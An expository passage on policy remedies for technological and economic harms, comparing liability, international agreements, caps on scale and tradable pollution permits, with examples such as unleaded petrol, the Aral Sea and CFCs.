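Better measures are enough when those who adopt them do not lose out to competitors. Facebook lost nothing by ignoring angry-face reactions when ranking posts. But a clinic that is liable for harm to gene-edited children might lose customers to one in a country without such liability, and then only an agreement between countries would help.

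An agreement between rivals does little when rivalry isn't causing the harm. A treaty limiting cotton exports, for example, would not have made Soviet planners weigh the damage to the Aral Sea.

Limits on scale are the bluntest remedy. Halving the number of cars in 1970 would have roughly halved the lead from their exhausts, while unleaded petrol removed nearly all of it and let people keep their cars. A cap on total energy use would treat a nuclear plant and a coal plant alike, although the coal plant kills far more people. Such limits make more sense when a harm rises with nearly all economic activity or when no cleaner substitute exists.

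Governments often cannot tell which explanation is right, so remedies that work under several of them are valuable. One example is issuing a fixed number of tradable permits for a pollutant. The permits make firms count the harm as a cost, bind every competitor in the country, and hold total pollution at the cap even if the economy grows or energy use rebounds. Dealing with foreign rivals still requires trade rules or a treaty. Permits cannot address a harm that nobody has discovered, such as the damage from CFCs before 1974, and they do not suit a technology so dangerous that even one use would be unacceptable.
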